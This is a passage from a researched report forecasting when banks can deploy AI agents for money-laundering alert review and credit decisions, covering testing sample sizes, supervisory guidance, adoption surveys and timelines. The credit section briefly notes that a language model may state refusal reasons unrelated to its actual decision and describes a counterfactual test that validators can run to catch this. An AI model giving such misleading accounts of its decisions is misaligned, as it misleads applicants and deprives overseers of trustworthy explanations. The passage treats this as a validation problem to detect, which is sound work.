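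A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors because of one unlucky case. The bank can allow a few errors if it tests more cases. Each row below gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is under 1%.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
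| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |

The bank has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it tests 299 cases, finds one error and then adds cases until the error rate looks low enough, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

These numbers apply to each kind of error separately. If 5% of alerts are suspicious, a random sample of 300 contains only about 15 suspicious ones. A model that gets all 15 right could still miss 18% of suspicious alerts in general. The bank needs about 300 suspicious alerts. Finding that many at random would mean going through roughly 6,000 alerts, so the bank should pick them from past investigations instead. It can test the harmless alerts in a separate sample.

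Comparing groups of customers takes even more cases. The bank needs about 765 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 3% error rate in one and a 1% error rate in the other.

The cases must also be independent, so 100 files run three times don't count as 300 cases. If a model does the first round of grading, people should recheck every failure and a random sample of the passes. A grader as accurate as the one in the accounting test would wrongly reject more correct answers than the 1% limit allows.

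Running the system costs less than the analysts' time. Gemini 4 Argon cost $4.38 per question on Finance Agent v2, and at that rate 1,049 cases would cost about $4,600. If two analysts each spent an hour on every case, they would need about 2,100 hours in total. A bank can spread that work over several models by reusing the analysts' decisions for each new model and adding recent cases as it goes.

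## Finding out what supervisors require

A system that passes a bank's internal test has reached its reliability date, but the bank can't use it until the permission date. Few of the rules state how long approval should take, so a forecaster has to identify the tasks the rules create and estimate the time for each.

### US guidance on model risk

Banks used statistical models to score loan applicants long before language models existed. Large banks have staff who test, approve and monitor such models, work known as model risk management. Three federal agencies supervise it: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks.

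On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced their main 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering checks. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC (2026) also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

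Under SR 26-2, the people who build a model test whether it works as intended, for example on data from a period they did not use to build it. Experts with enough independence and authority to force changes then validate the model by looking for errors and limitations. They examine its design and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Validation normally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent business need can start using the model earlier, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Monitoring continues afterwards because customers, products and markets change.

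Banks buy many of their models, and suppliers may keep the code and data secret. Even when they do, sound practice under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes understanding a bought model's design and checking its results.

These terms are looser than the old ones. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new guidance sets no interval. The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank if managing a model badly leads it to break the law or engage in unsafe practices.

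For anyone forecasting the use of language models, the most important part is a footnote. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank has to choose controls for them under its general risk management. The parts of a single alert process can therefore differ in status:

| Part of the process | Status under SR 26-2 |
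|---|---|
| A fixed rule that flags every cash deposit above a set amount | Outside, as a simple rule with no statistical theory behind it |
| A machine-learning score that ranks alerts by risk | Covered |
| A language-model agent that investigates an alert and proposes closing it | Outside, so general risk management applies |

The agent replaces the most human judgment and is covered by the least specific guidance. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to manage the risks of generative AI. In April the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents, so more specific guidance may follow.

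### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), which introduces a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The framework accompanied News Release 2026-97. The bulletin's title is misleading because the OCC, following a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law had called artificial intelligence, including quite simple systems.

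The framework creates no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But banks typically comply closely with such guidance, as Schroeder notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). A planner can treat the framework as a list of questions an examiner will probably ask.

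The OCC groups 16 components into six pillars. The last column below, which does not come from the OCC, gives examples of what a bank might prepare for an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | What a bank might prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | A written limit: it may close low-risk alerts but not block an account |
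| Risk | What happens if its output is wrong | An estimate of how many suspicious alerts it would miss each month |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | Read-only access to accounts, and human approval for some cases |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager who receives monthly error figures |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and recovers | A rehearsed procedure for switching it off and returning alerts to analysts |
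| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Repeated tests, stored logs and an internal audit |

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each output, as at the sign-off stage. A human "on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank that lets an agent close alerts without case-by-case review would need at least a human on the loop. Auditing a few closures at the end of each month might not be enough, because by then the agent has closed thousands of others that nobody could have stopped.

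The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. A system's tier can depend on the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has, how closely people oversee it and whether the bank can reverse a decision. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

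The same language model could therefore be in a low tier when it drafts case summaries and a high tier when it closes alerts by itself. Approval at one stage doesn't carry over to the next, so a forecast needs a separate permission date for each stage. Uses that assist staff will probably be permitted first. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes how the OCC in the spring supported banks' "measured approach", in which human oversight stays part of the workflow and most uses concern productivity and customer experience.

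### The state examiners' guide

Most US banks have two supervisors, a state agency and a federal regulator other than the OCC. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) puts the share at 79%, by number of banks rather than assets. State agencies are also the primary regulators of nonbank financial firms, such as many online lenders.

In September 2026 the conference published a guide for state examiners. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It covers the generative systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). A smaller bank can use the document list as a work plan, since it may have to hand over those documents in an examination.

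Banks can also use controls from a framework that bank executives and regulators developed together and the Treasury Department released in February. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the framework includes a matrix of risks and controls, along with a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI.

### From guidance to a calendar

The federal guidance sets no duration for validation or approval, so the bank has to estimate one from the work involved. The months below are only an illustration for an alert-review agent that acts with human sign-off.

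| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Define the permitted use, classify the risk, request the supplier's documents | 1 |
| Validators draw a fresh sample of past alerts and have analysts grade it | 4 |
| Validators review the design, the results and the supplier's evidence | 2 |
| The bank corrects faults, trains reviewers and gets its risk committee's approval | 2 |
| Total | 9 |

Grading the 1,049-case test takes about 2,100 hours of analysts' time. The four-month estimate assumes four analysts who can each spare 130 hours a month. Eight analysts would need two months, so a bank can shorten the grading by assigning more of them. It can also write the documents while developers are still testing. Better AI would help with the paperwork but wouldn't change how often the risk committee meets.

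Validation takes six of the nine months. The total matches the earlier example, in which a bank's tests succeeded in January 2027 and it received approval that October.

### Refusing a loan in the United States

Consumer lenders have legal duties that don't depend on the model guidance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Any reasons it gives for a refusal must be the principal ones, and "your score was too low" isn't an acceptable reason.

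A language model can write a fluent reason that had little to do with its decision. Validators can check for this by rerunning refused applications with the stated problem removed. Suppose the stated reason for a refusal is that debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income. If the system still refuses when the figure is 25%, debt may not have been the main reason. The applicant could also have had two problems that would each justify a refusal, so validators should run another test with all the stated problems removed together. If the system still refuses, the decision depends on something missing from the explanation.

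A lender can avoid much of this by using the language model only to read payslips and bank statements, and leaving the decision to a conventional scoring model. The reasons for the decision then come from a model that the lender understands and SR 26-2 covers. The lender still has to test how well the language model reads documents, but this design will probably get approved sooner than an agent that decides the whole case.

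Discrimination law is less settled. Treating applicants differently because of race or sex is illegal everywhere in the US. The dispute is over disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group without a good business reason. In 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop it from Regulation B. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that housing law covers disparate impact still matters for mortgages.

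State AI laws also differ. Texas's law prohibits intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. The law firm Orrick calls this intent requirement a material difference from Colorado's AI law.

The federal change may save a lender less time than it seems. People can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for up to five years, and by then another administration may have restored the test. A national lender would be wise to keep comparing error rates between groups, even though that takes hundreds of test cases from each group.

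### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The developer of such a system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer carries out the required conformity assessment itself. A lender that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

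Under the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments, these duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender that launches a system in September 2027 might therefore be exempt at first, but replacing the underlying language model could well end that. Building the system to the high-risk standard from the start makes more sense.

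EU data protection law already restricts the last stage of deployment. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. If a lender relies on an exception, such as the need for a quick decision on a contract, the applicant can still demand human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, so a lender can't avoid the rule by having an employee pass the score along.

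### Who answers for a closed alert

If an agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, the bank is responsible. A contract can require the supplier to pay compensation, but it can't transfer the bank's duty under the US Bank Secrecy Act to report suspicious activity. The bank must also designate a compliance officer, and individuals can be liable. In 2017 a former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram paid $250,000 to settle a case over failures in its anti-money-laundering programme.

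If an agent closes a case without human sign-off, the record names no analyst who approved the closure, and the compliance officer has to explain a decision that no employee made. The bank therefore needs to store the agent's inputs, its reasons and the exact version of the model. Running the case again a year later may not reproduce the decision, and by then the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

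Banks generally have 30 days to file a report after they first detect facts that may call for one. If an agent collected such facts and then closed the alert, a supervisor might argue that the 30 days had already begun. A cautious bank would audit a sample of closures every week so it could still file on time if it found a mistake.

Unlike credit, a bank's own money-laundering checks aren't on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so the December 2027 date doesn't apply to them. But a separate EU regulation on money laundering applies from 10 July 2027. It allows banks to use AI for customer checks and requires meaningful human intervention in decisions such as refusing a customer. It doesn't list closing an alert among those decisions. An EU bank might therefore get permission for an agent to close alerts by itself, while a person still has to approve every decision to refuse a customer.

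### The UK and Singapore

UK supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to AI. A named senior manager is personally accountable for each main area of a bank's business, including the systems it uses. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk cover AI and don't exclude generative systems. They have been in force since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. A bank operating in the UK and the US may have to put its alert agent through formal model validation in the UK, while the US guidance doesn't specify which controls to use.

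In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover generative AI and agents, with a 12-month transition period after the final version. This gives planners in Singapore a date by which their controls should be ready, which the US guidance doesn't provide.

### When validation takes longer than a model stays new

Suppose validation takes six months and the supplier releases a better model every three. By the time the bank approves a model, two newer ones are out. If the bank validates one model at a time, it uses each for six months, so each is a year old when the bank replaces it.

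It would help if the bank started validating every new model on its release, though it would then always have two validations under way. It could instead validate the whole system once and then spend only six weeks retesting it with each new model. The last column shows how much the best time horizon grows after the model in use is released, assuming the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Approach | Age of the model in use | Growth in the best horizon since its release |
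|---|---|---|
| One six-month validation at a time | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 10 times |
| A six-month validation for every release | 6 to 9 months | 3 to 6 times |
| A six-week retest for every release | 1.5 to 4.5 months | 1.3 to 2.4 times |

The effect on a forecast is smaller than these ratios suggest, because a model that meets the bank's standard remains usable after newer ones come out, and the delay doesn't grow over time. If the bank validates one model at a time, it approves a sufficiently good model six to nine months after the first one is released, depending on whether that release falls at the start or in the middle of a validation.

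The bank has a more serious problem if the supplier withdraws the old model. If the supplier gives two months' notice and the bank has no replacement under validation, the bank will have no approved system for four months. At 10,000 alerts a month and one hour per alert, that leaves 40,000 hours of work for analysts the bank may no longer employ. A bank should negotiate a longer notice period before it reduces its staff.

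The US guidance does not fix validation at six months. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC accepts that a bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its checks to how fast a system changes and to its reliance on continuously updated models. This leaves room for a six-week retest, and the bank can save most of the analysts' time by reusing its graded alerts.

Frequent retesting raises the risk of approving an unacceptable model. A test with 95% confidence passes an unacceptable model up to 5% of the time. If a bank tests four such models in a year, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 19%. Reusing the same cases saves money but lets the bank gradually tune its instructions to them, so it should replace some each time.

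The new model may also make different mistakes. If the old and new models each get 2% of 10,000 alerts wrong, they could disagree on as many as 400. The bank can run both for a month and have analysts examine every disagreement, which would take up to 400 hours and show reviewers what to look for. In the EU, the developer of a credit system doesn't need a new conformity assessment for a model replacement that it planned for and assessed in the original one.

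### Too slow or too early

Banks often complain that unclear rules hold them back. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, warned the White House's science office of barriers from "a lack of regulatory clarity". The association has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint has some support. When language models first spread, many banks banned AI outright, and regulators offered more warnings than practical advice. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, similarly criticizes SR 26-2 for leaving it to bankers to sort out the problems of agents.

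Harker (2026) is less concerned, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The six pillars support this, since a bank with good general controls would already have many of the documents. But the bank can't learn from the pillars how low an error rate has to be. An examiner could accept a 1% rate of missed suspicious alerts at one bank and object to it at another.

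Others worry that supervisors will allow AI too early. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted new standards that focus criticism of banks on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

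A bank that deploys AI early for money-laundering checks because nobody objected could lose everything it saved. A wrongly closed alert usually costs the bank nothing at the time, so poor records and missing tests may be the only early signs of trouble. If a supervisor later orders the bank to review a year's closed alerts again, 120,000 alerts at an hour each would occupy nearly 70 analysts for a year.

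Both complaints can be true, because some banks wait for rules that may never come and others take a lack of criticism as permission. Neither side has measured how many months the rules add or remove, so a bank's best estimate still comes from its own list of tasks. For alert review with human sign-off, nine months after the reliability date is a reasonable starting point. A bank that doubles the number of analysts grading cases and prepares its documents early could take about six months. A bank that insists on waiting for final US guidance on agents can't plan a deployment date.

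## Estimating how long financial firms take to adopt

A year after a bank gets approval to use an alert-review agent, analysts may still handle most of the alerts. The bank has to connect the agent to its records, train the reviewers and move the work over in stages. Forecasters usually estimate this delay from adoption surveys, whose figures for 2026 range from about a quarter of firms to nearly all.

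### What adoption surveys count

Much of that range comes from the wording of the question. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to within six months. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026), the new wording put the share of businesses using AI at 20%, double the share under the old wording, so use would appear to double within a few months if a forecaster joined the two series.

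Other surveys use looser or different tests of adoption. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's measure with those of the consultancy McKinsey and the payments company Ramp. The Census figure below comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Who did the counting | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September to October 2026 | A US business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
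| Ramp, September 2026 | A US business in Ramp's data paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | A respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Ramp's figure covers only the businesses in its transaction data, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as more than half of all businesses.

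The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May, compared with 19.8% of all businesses. Poets&Quants for Undergrads quotes a later figure of 36.0% for the sector. These shares count a five-person insurance broker and a national bank as one business each, so they are weak evidence about large banks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts AI use at 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services.

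Even at firms that use AI, its role is usually small. The working paper finds that 57% of adopters across the economy use it in three or fewer business functions. In a separate summary, the U.S. Census Bureau reports that 66% of adopters use it only to help with existing tasks. A bank where one team drafts emails with a chatbot and a bank that has automated its loan processing both count as adopters.

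### What UK firms let their agents do

UK supervisors ask firms directly about their use of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers banks, insurers, investment firms and others. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms answered and 86% of them use AI. A smaller group of 105 completed the full survey, including the questions about agents. The last column gives the nearest of the four deployment stages, which the regulators don't use.

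| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Nearest deployment stage |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | Assistance to staff |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | Action without case-by-case review, on narrow tasks |
| Act, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | Partly sign-off, partly action without review |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement | 2% | Action without case-by-case review |

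A firm can appear in several rows. The 2% represents roughly two firms, and because the sample is so small, the true share could be from under 1% to about 7%.

The 46% is more surprising because it means nearly half of these firms already let software agents act within limits. Most of these actions are not ones a supervisor would worry about. The most common agents help with office work and coding. Agents handle automated customer communications at 16% of firms, or 34% if deployments planned for the coming year are included. For sensitive actions such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, the share is at most 9%, including planned deployments.

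Surveys that firms choose to answer probably over-represent those with something to report. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, noted that the survey was open to all firms until 31 July. "Deployed" may also include trials. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), which found that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved beyond a pilot. The law firm suspects that most of that 21% are young technology companies selling products with the regulatory rules built in.

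A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, seems to contradict the UK results. According to CIO Dive, the report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all financial firms, compared with 2% in the UK. The most likely explanation is that the two surveys define "autonomy" differently. If the Alliance's definition includes acting within preset rules, the comparable UK figure is at least 46%, and the surveys roughly agree.

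Suppliers' surveys find even wider use. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports that Finastra, a software company, found that 99% of UK financial firms use AI. That figure is of little use to a planner, because it was bound to approach 100% once office software included AI.

### Three cases at named banks

The US bank BNY has gone further than most. Accenture's *Top Banking Trends 2026* (2026) describes BNY's "digital employees", agents with their own identities and system logins that work under supervision alongside human teams. CIO Dive adds that staff can build other agents on the bank's internal platform, Eliza, and that the digital employees carry out tasks, so they do more than draft. BNY has reached the sign-off stage if a supervisor approves each action, or the stage after it if the supervisor only watches the results.

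Citi is piloting agents that build client profiles and manage workflows. According to Accenture, the system moves work between people and machines depending on the context. If the system wrongly classifies a client's file as routine, a specialist may never see it, so a bank copying this design would have to test the routing as well as the profiles.

凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story from 13 November, reports that the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater still don't allow AI to decide trades by itself. All four can afford the best models, so cost is probably not the reason.

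Customer-facing AI systems are less common than internal ones. S&P Global analysed three years of earnings calls and presentations from about 550 banks. In the third quarter of 2025, 43% of banks reported using AI internally and 9% reported using it in customer-facing systems. Most chatbots still passed complex questions to staff.

### How well firms predict their own adoption

Industry surveys often record what executives expect, and one such figure has circulated with the wrong date. Okoone, a consultancy, wrote in January 2026 that 56% of banking executives expected wide adoption of agents in credit decisions and customer checks "by 2026". The figure comes from Accenture's 2025 survey of bank IT executives about the next three years, so their forecast is for 2028. The 56% is also a share of executives, not a forecast of how many banks will have agents in those functions.

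It is too early to check the forecast. The UK survey gives some reason to doubt it, since at most 9% of firms expect agents to approve customer outcomes by mid-2027. But an agent that gathers payslips for a loan officer would count as adoption in credit assessment without approving anything, and by that definition the executives may well be right.

Firms have predicted their own simple use of AI quite accurately:

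| Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|
| UK, 2022: 58% of firms used AI and 14% more planned to within three years | 75% in 2024 |
| UK, 2024: 75% used AI and 10% more planned to within three years | 86% in 2026 |
| US, early 2025: about 9% of businesses planned to use AI within six months | In line with the plans by the end of June |
| US, December 2025 to May 2026: 20% to 23% expected to use AI within six months | 24.6% by early October 2026 |

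The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the 2022 and 2024 plans, and the early-2025 comparison comes from the Federal Reserve (2026). In both UK cases, use reached the planned level about a year early. The regulators warn that differences in respondents and scope limit such comparisons, so an error of a few percentage points means little.

In December 2025, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* quoted a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. That looks far too low compared with the UK figure of 80%, but too high compared with the Cambridge figure of 21% beyond the pilot stage. Whether the forecast comes true depends on what "using" means, so it is useless for setting a date.

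Executives' predictions about the effects of AI have less support than their predictions about using it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three. These forecasts may prove correct, but they predict effects that most of the executives have not yet seen at their own firms.

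A planner should take the 9% ceiling for sensitive actions seriously because it is a one-year forecast by firms about their own behaviour, the kind of forecast that has been most accurate.

### How long earlier technologies took

Finance has automated judgement before, with credit scoring. Fair Isaac sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958 and introduced its general-purpose FICO score in 1989. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from US lenders, began asking for such scores in 1995, 37 years after the first system but only six years after a standard product that any lender could use.

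Credit scoring spread faster in small-business lending. Fair Isaac began selling a score for these loans in the mid-1990s, and by January 1998 about three in five of the large banks that answered a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey were using scoring for them. That figure includes both banks that let the score decide small loans and banks that gave it to a loan officer as one input.

In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each released automated underwriting software that assessed a mortgage application in minutes. By the early 2000s, lenders normally used it for loans they sold to the two companies, though staff still checked documents and handled the applications that the software referred to them. Lenders had a strong reason to adopt it because the buyer of the loan had built the software and would accept its assessment. No supervisor has offered banks a comparable assurance about language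 models.

Cloud computing took longer. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and the FCA published its guidance for firms using the cloud in 2016. Even Capital One, which was among the banks most committed to the cloud, took about six years to go from eight data centres in 2014 to none in 2020.

Generative AI has spread among financial firms much faster than cloud computing did, but no faster than small-business credit scoring spread among large banks. S&P Global cites surveys in which 21% of financial firms were using generative AI in January 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release, and about a third were using it a year later.

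| Technology | Start | Later point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business credit scoring | Mid-1990s | About 60% of large banks surveyed, 1998 | About 3 years |
| General credit scores in mortgages | 1989 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ask for them, 1995 | 6 years |
| Automated mortgage underwriting | 1995 | Normal for loans sold to the two companies, early 2000s | 5 to 8 years |
| Cloud computing at Capital One | 2006 | Last data centre closed, 2020 | 14 years |
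| Generative AI | November 2022 | About a third of financial firms, January 2025 | 2 years |

These periods overstate the adoption lag, which starts only when a system is good enough for the job. Early cloud services lacked controls that banks needed, and lenders had to collect evidence that a score built for credit cards also predicted mortgage defaults. The generative AI row understates the lag because it counts any use as adoption, and most of that use was low-risk.

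### Reading a pace from the surveys

Odds (here adopters divided by non-adopters) are a better basis for a trend than percentages, as with test scores. The UK shares of 58%, 75% and 86% correspond to odds of 1.4, 3 and 6.1, so the odds doubled about every 22 months over four years. For generative AI, the rise from 21% to a third gives a doubling time of about 13 months.

If the full 9% of UK firms let agents take a given sensitive action by July 2027, the odds would have to double another 3.3 times to reach half of firms. At the two rates just calculated, that would happen between early 2031 and autumn 2033.

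Agents that only assist have spread much faster. If we guess that one UK firm in 20 had them at the start of 2025, the rise to 80% by July 2026 implies that the odds of a firm having them doubled every three months. At that pace, half of firms would let agents take the sensitive action by spring 2028. The three-to-five-year difference between these dates depends on whether firms will treat an agent that approves loans like one that summarises documents. The surveys contain no evidence that they will, though a few years of good results from assistants could change their minds.

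### Do organisations or models set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

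Bank surveys give this view a good deal of support. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes a large gap between experiments and firm-wide use, and 76% of respondents at large institutions find it hard to measure AI's value. A manager who can't show a benefit will struggle to get money for the next step. S&P Global found that collecting and preparing data takes up about 35% of financial firms' AI workload, more than training and running models. Firms with conflicting customer databases would still have to reconcile them after adopting a better model.

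One argument for faster adoption is that firms now have less to build. Ten years ago, a bank that wanted a fraud model needed its own data scientists and years of labelled cases, whereas a language model is already trained and will attempt the task from written instructions. CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) finds that generative AI and agents are already more widely used than older machine-learning methods, and suggests lower engineering barriers as a reason. More than half of the firms it surveyed spend under $100,000 a year on AI, yet report mature use of these systems. In the UK, foundation models made up 17% of AI use cases in 2024, and generative systems, a similar category, now make up 56% of the AI systems that firms report.

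The FCA's *Mills Review* concludes that AI is developing at a rate "earlier technological shifts did not match", and that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. If that is right, estimates based on how long firms took to adopt credit scores or the cloud will be too long for AI.

Buying ready-made software postpones some of the work, though. A bank can install a supplier's system in a week and then spend months learning enough about it to defend its use. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that UK firms consider highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms say they understand these external systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances.

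Falling prices are a weaker argument than they look. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose an agent costs $4.38 per alert, as the leading model did per question on the Finance Agent test, and an analyst costs $50 an hour. For 10,000 one-hour alerts a month, the costs would be:

| | Model | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
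| Analysts do everything | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Agent, with a ten-minute human check | $44,000 | $83,000 | $127,000 |
| The same, after a 13-fold fall in price | $3,000 | $83,000 | $87,000 |

The agent already saves three-quarters of the cost, and another year of price cuts would save a further 8%. A bank that hasn't adopted it at today's price is probably waiting for something other than a lower price. Prices matter more for work that no one could afford to do by hand, such as reading the notes on every payment.

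The strongest argument for a short lag is that AI can do part of the installation. Accenture describes a bank that moved an old system to new software 30% faster with AI assistants and saved $20 million. It also reports that AI agents at the Australian bank Westpac finish complex migration and testing tasks in hours instead of weeks. Accenture sells this kind of work, so its examples are likely to be among the most successful projects.

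The earlier alert-review example took 21 months from a successful test to routine use, nine for approval and 12 for installation. If half of the installation is software work, doing that work 30% faster saves less than a month and a half. Doing it ten times as fast saves over five months and cuts the total to about 16 months. The rest of the time goes on training reviewers, moving alerts over in batches and waiting for committees. A bank could shorten those steps without AI if it thought the risk acceptable.

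So the two sides disagree less about AI assistance, which is already spreading quickly, than about when firms will let AI systems act. If the next UK survey finds that well over 9% of firms have agents approving customer outcomes or initiating payments in mid-2027, firms will have moved faster than they planned, and the long historical lags will look like a poor guide.

### A range for each stage

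A single bank's lag is easier to estimate from its parts than from an industry curve, because the curve includes firms that have chosen to wait. Each range below starts when the system is reliable enough for that stage and ends with routine use. The durations are judgements informed by the cases above. They include approval, so adding the nine months again would count it twice.

| Stage | Parts | Total lag |
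|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Access to past cases, a supplier contract and a small team | 1 to 6 months after a model's release |
| Assistance to staff | About 3 months for approval, 3 to 15 for connection and training | 6 to 18 months |
| Action with human sign-off | 6 to 9 months for approval, 6 to 18 for installation, up to 9 for a failed first attempt | 1 to 3 years |
| Action without case-by-case review | The sign-off stage, then 6 to 12 months of results, 3 to 9 for a new approval and 3 to 15 for expansion | 2 to 6 years |

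A pilot needs no reliability date, because its purpose is to find out how reliable the system is.

The allowance for failed attempts depends on how often projects fail. S&P Global assumed that firms abandon 48% of their AI spending, in line with a 2025 survey. If each attempt had a 48% chance of failing after nine months and the bank always tried again, failures would add about eight months on average, extending the 21-month example to 29 months. Failure rates have probably fallen as models have improved, but the older data problems remain.

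The upper estimate of six years for action without review is close to the time Capital One took to move to the cloud, and is within the range for automated underwriting. It would suit a bank that has several unconnected record systems and is automating a function where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as refusing customers. One to two years is more realistic for narrow actions that staff can easily undo, such as requesting a missing document, since 46% of the UK firms surveyed already let agents act within preset rules.

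Stages can also overlap. If a bank is already running the agent with sign-off when the agent becomes reliable enough to act alone, it has completed the first part of the last row, and one to three years remain. The bank could shorten that further by recording every case where a reviewer overruled the agent, starting on the first day of sign-off. It would then already have the 6 to 12 months of results it needs for the new approval by the time the agent is good enough.

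## Putting the steps together in a dated forecast

A large US bank receives 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month and decides a similar number of consumer loan applications. It wants to know when AI agents could take over each job. Both forecasts start from the 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, and each gives a date for routine use at this one bank.

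### Stating the two tasks

| | Money-laundering alerts | Consumer credit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Investigate an alert, then propose closing it or passing it on | Read an application, decide, and give the main reasons for any refusal |
| Skilled human time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
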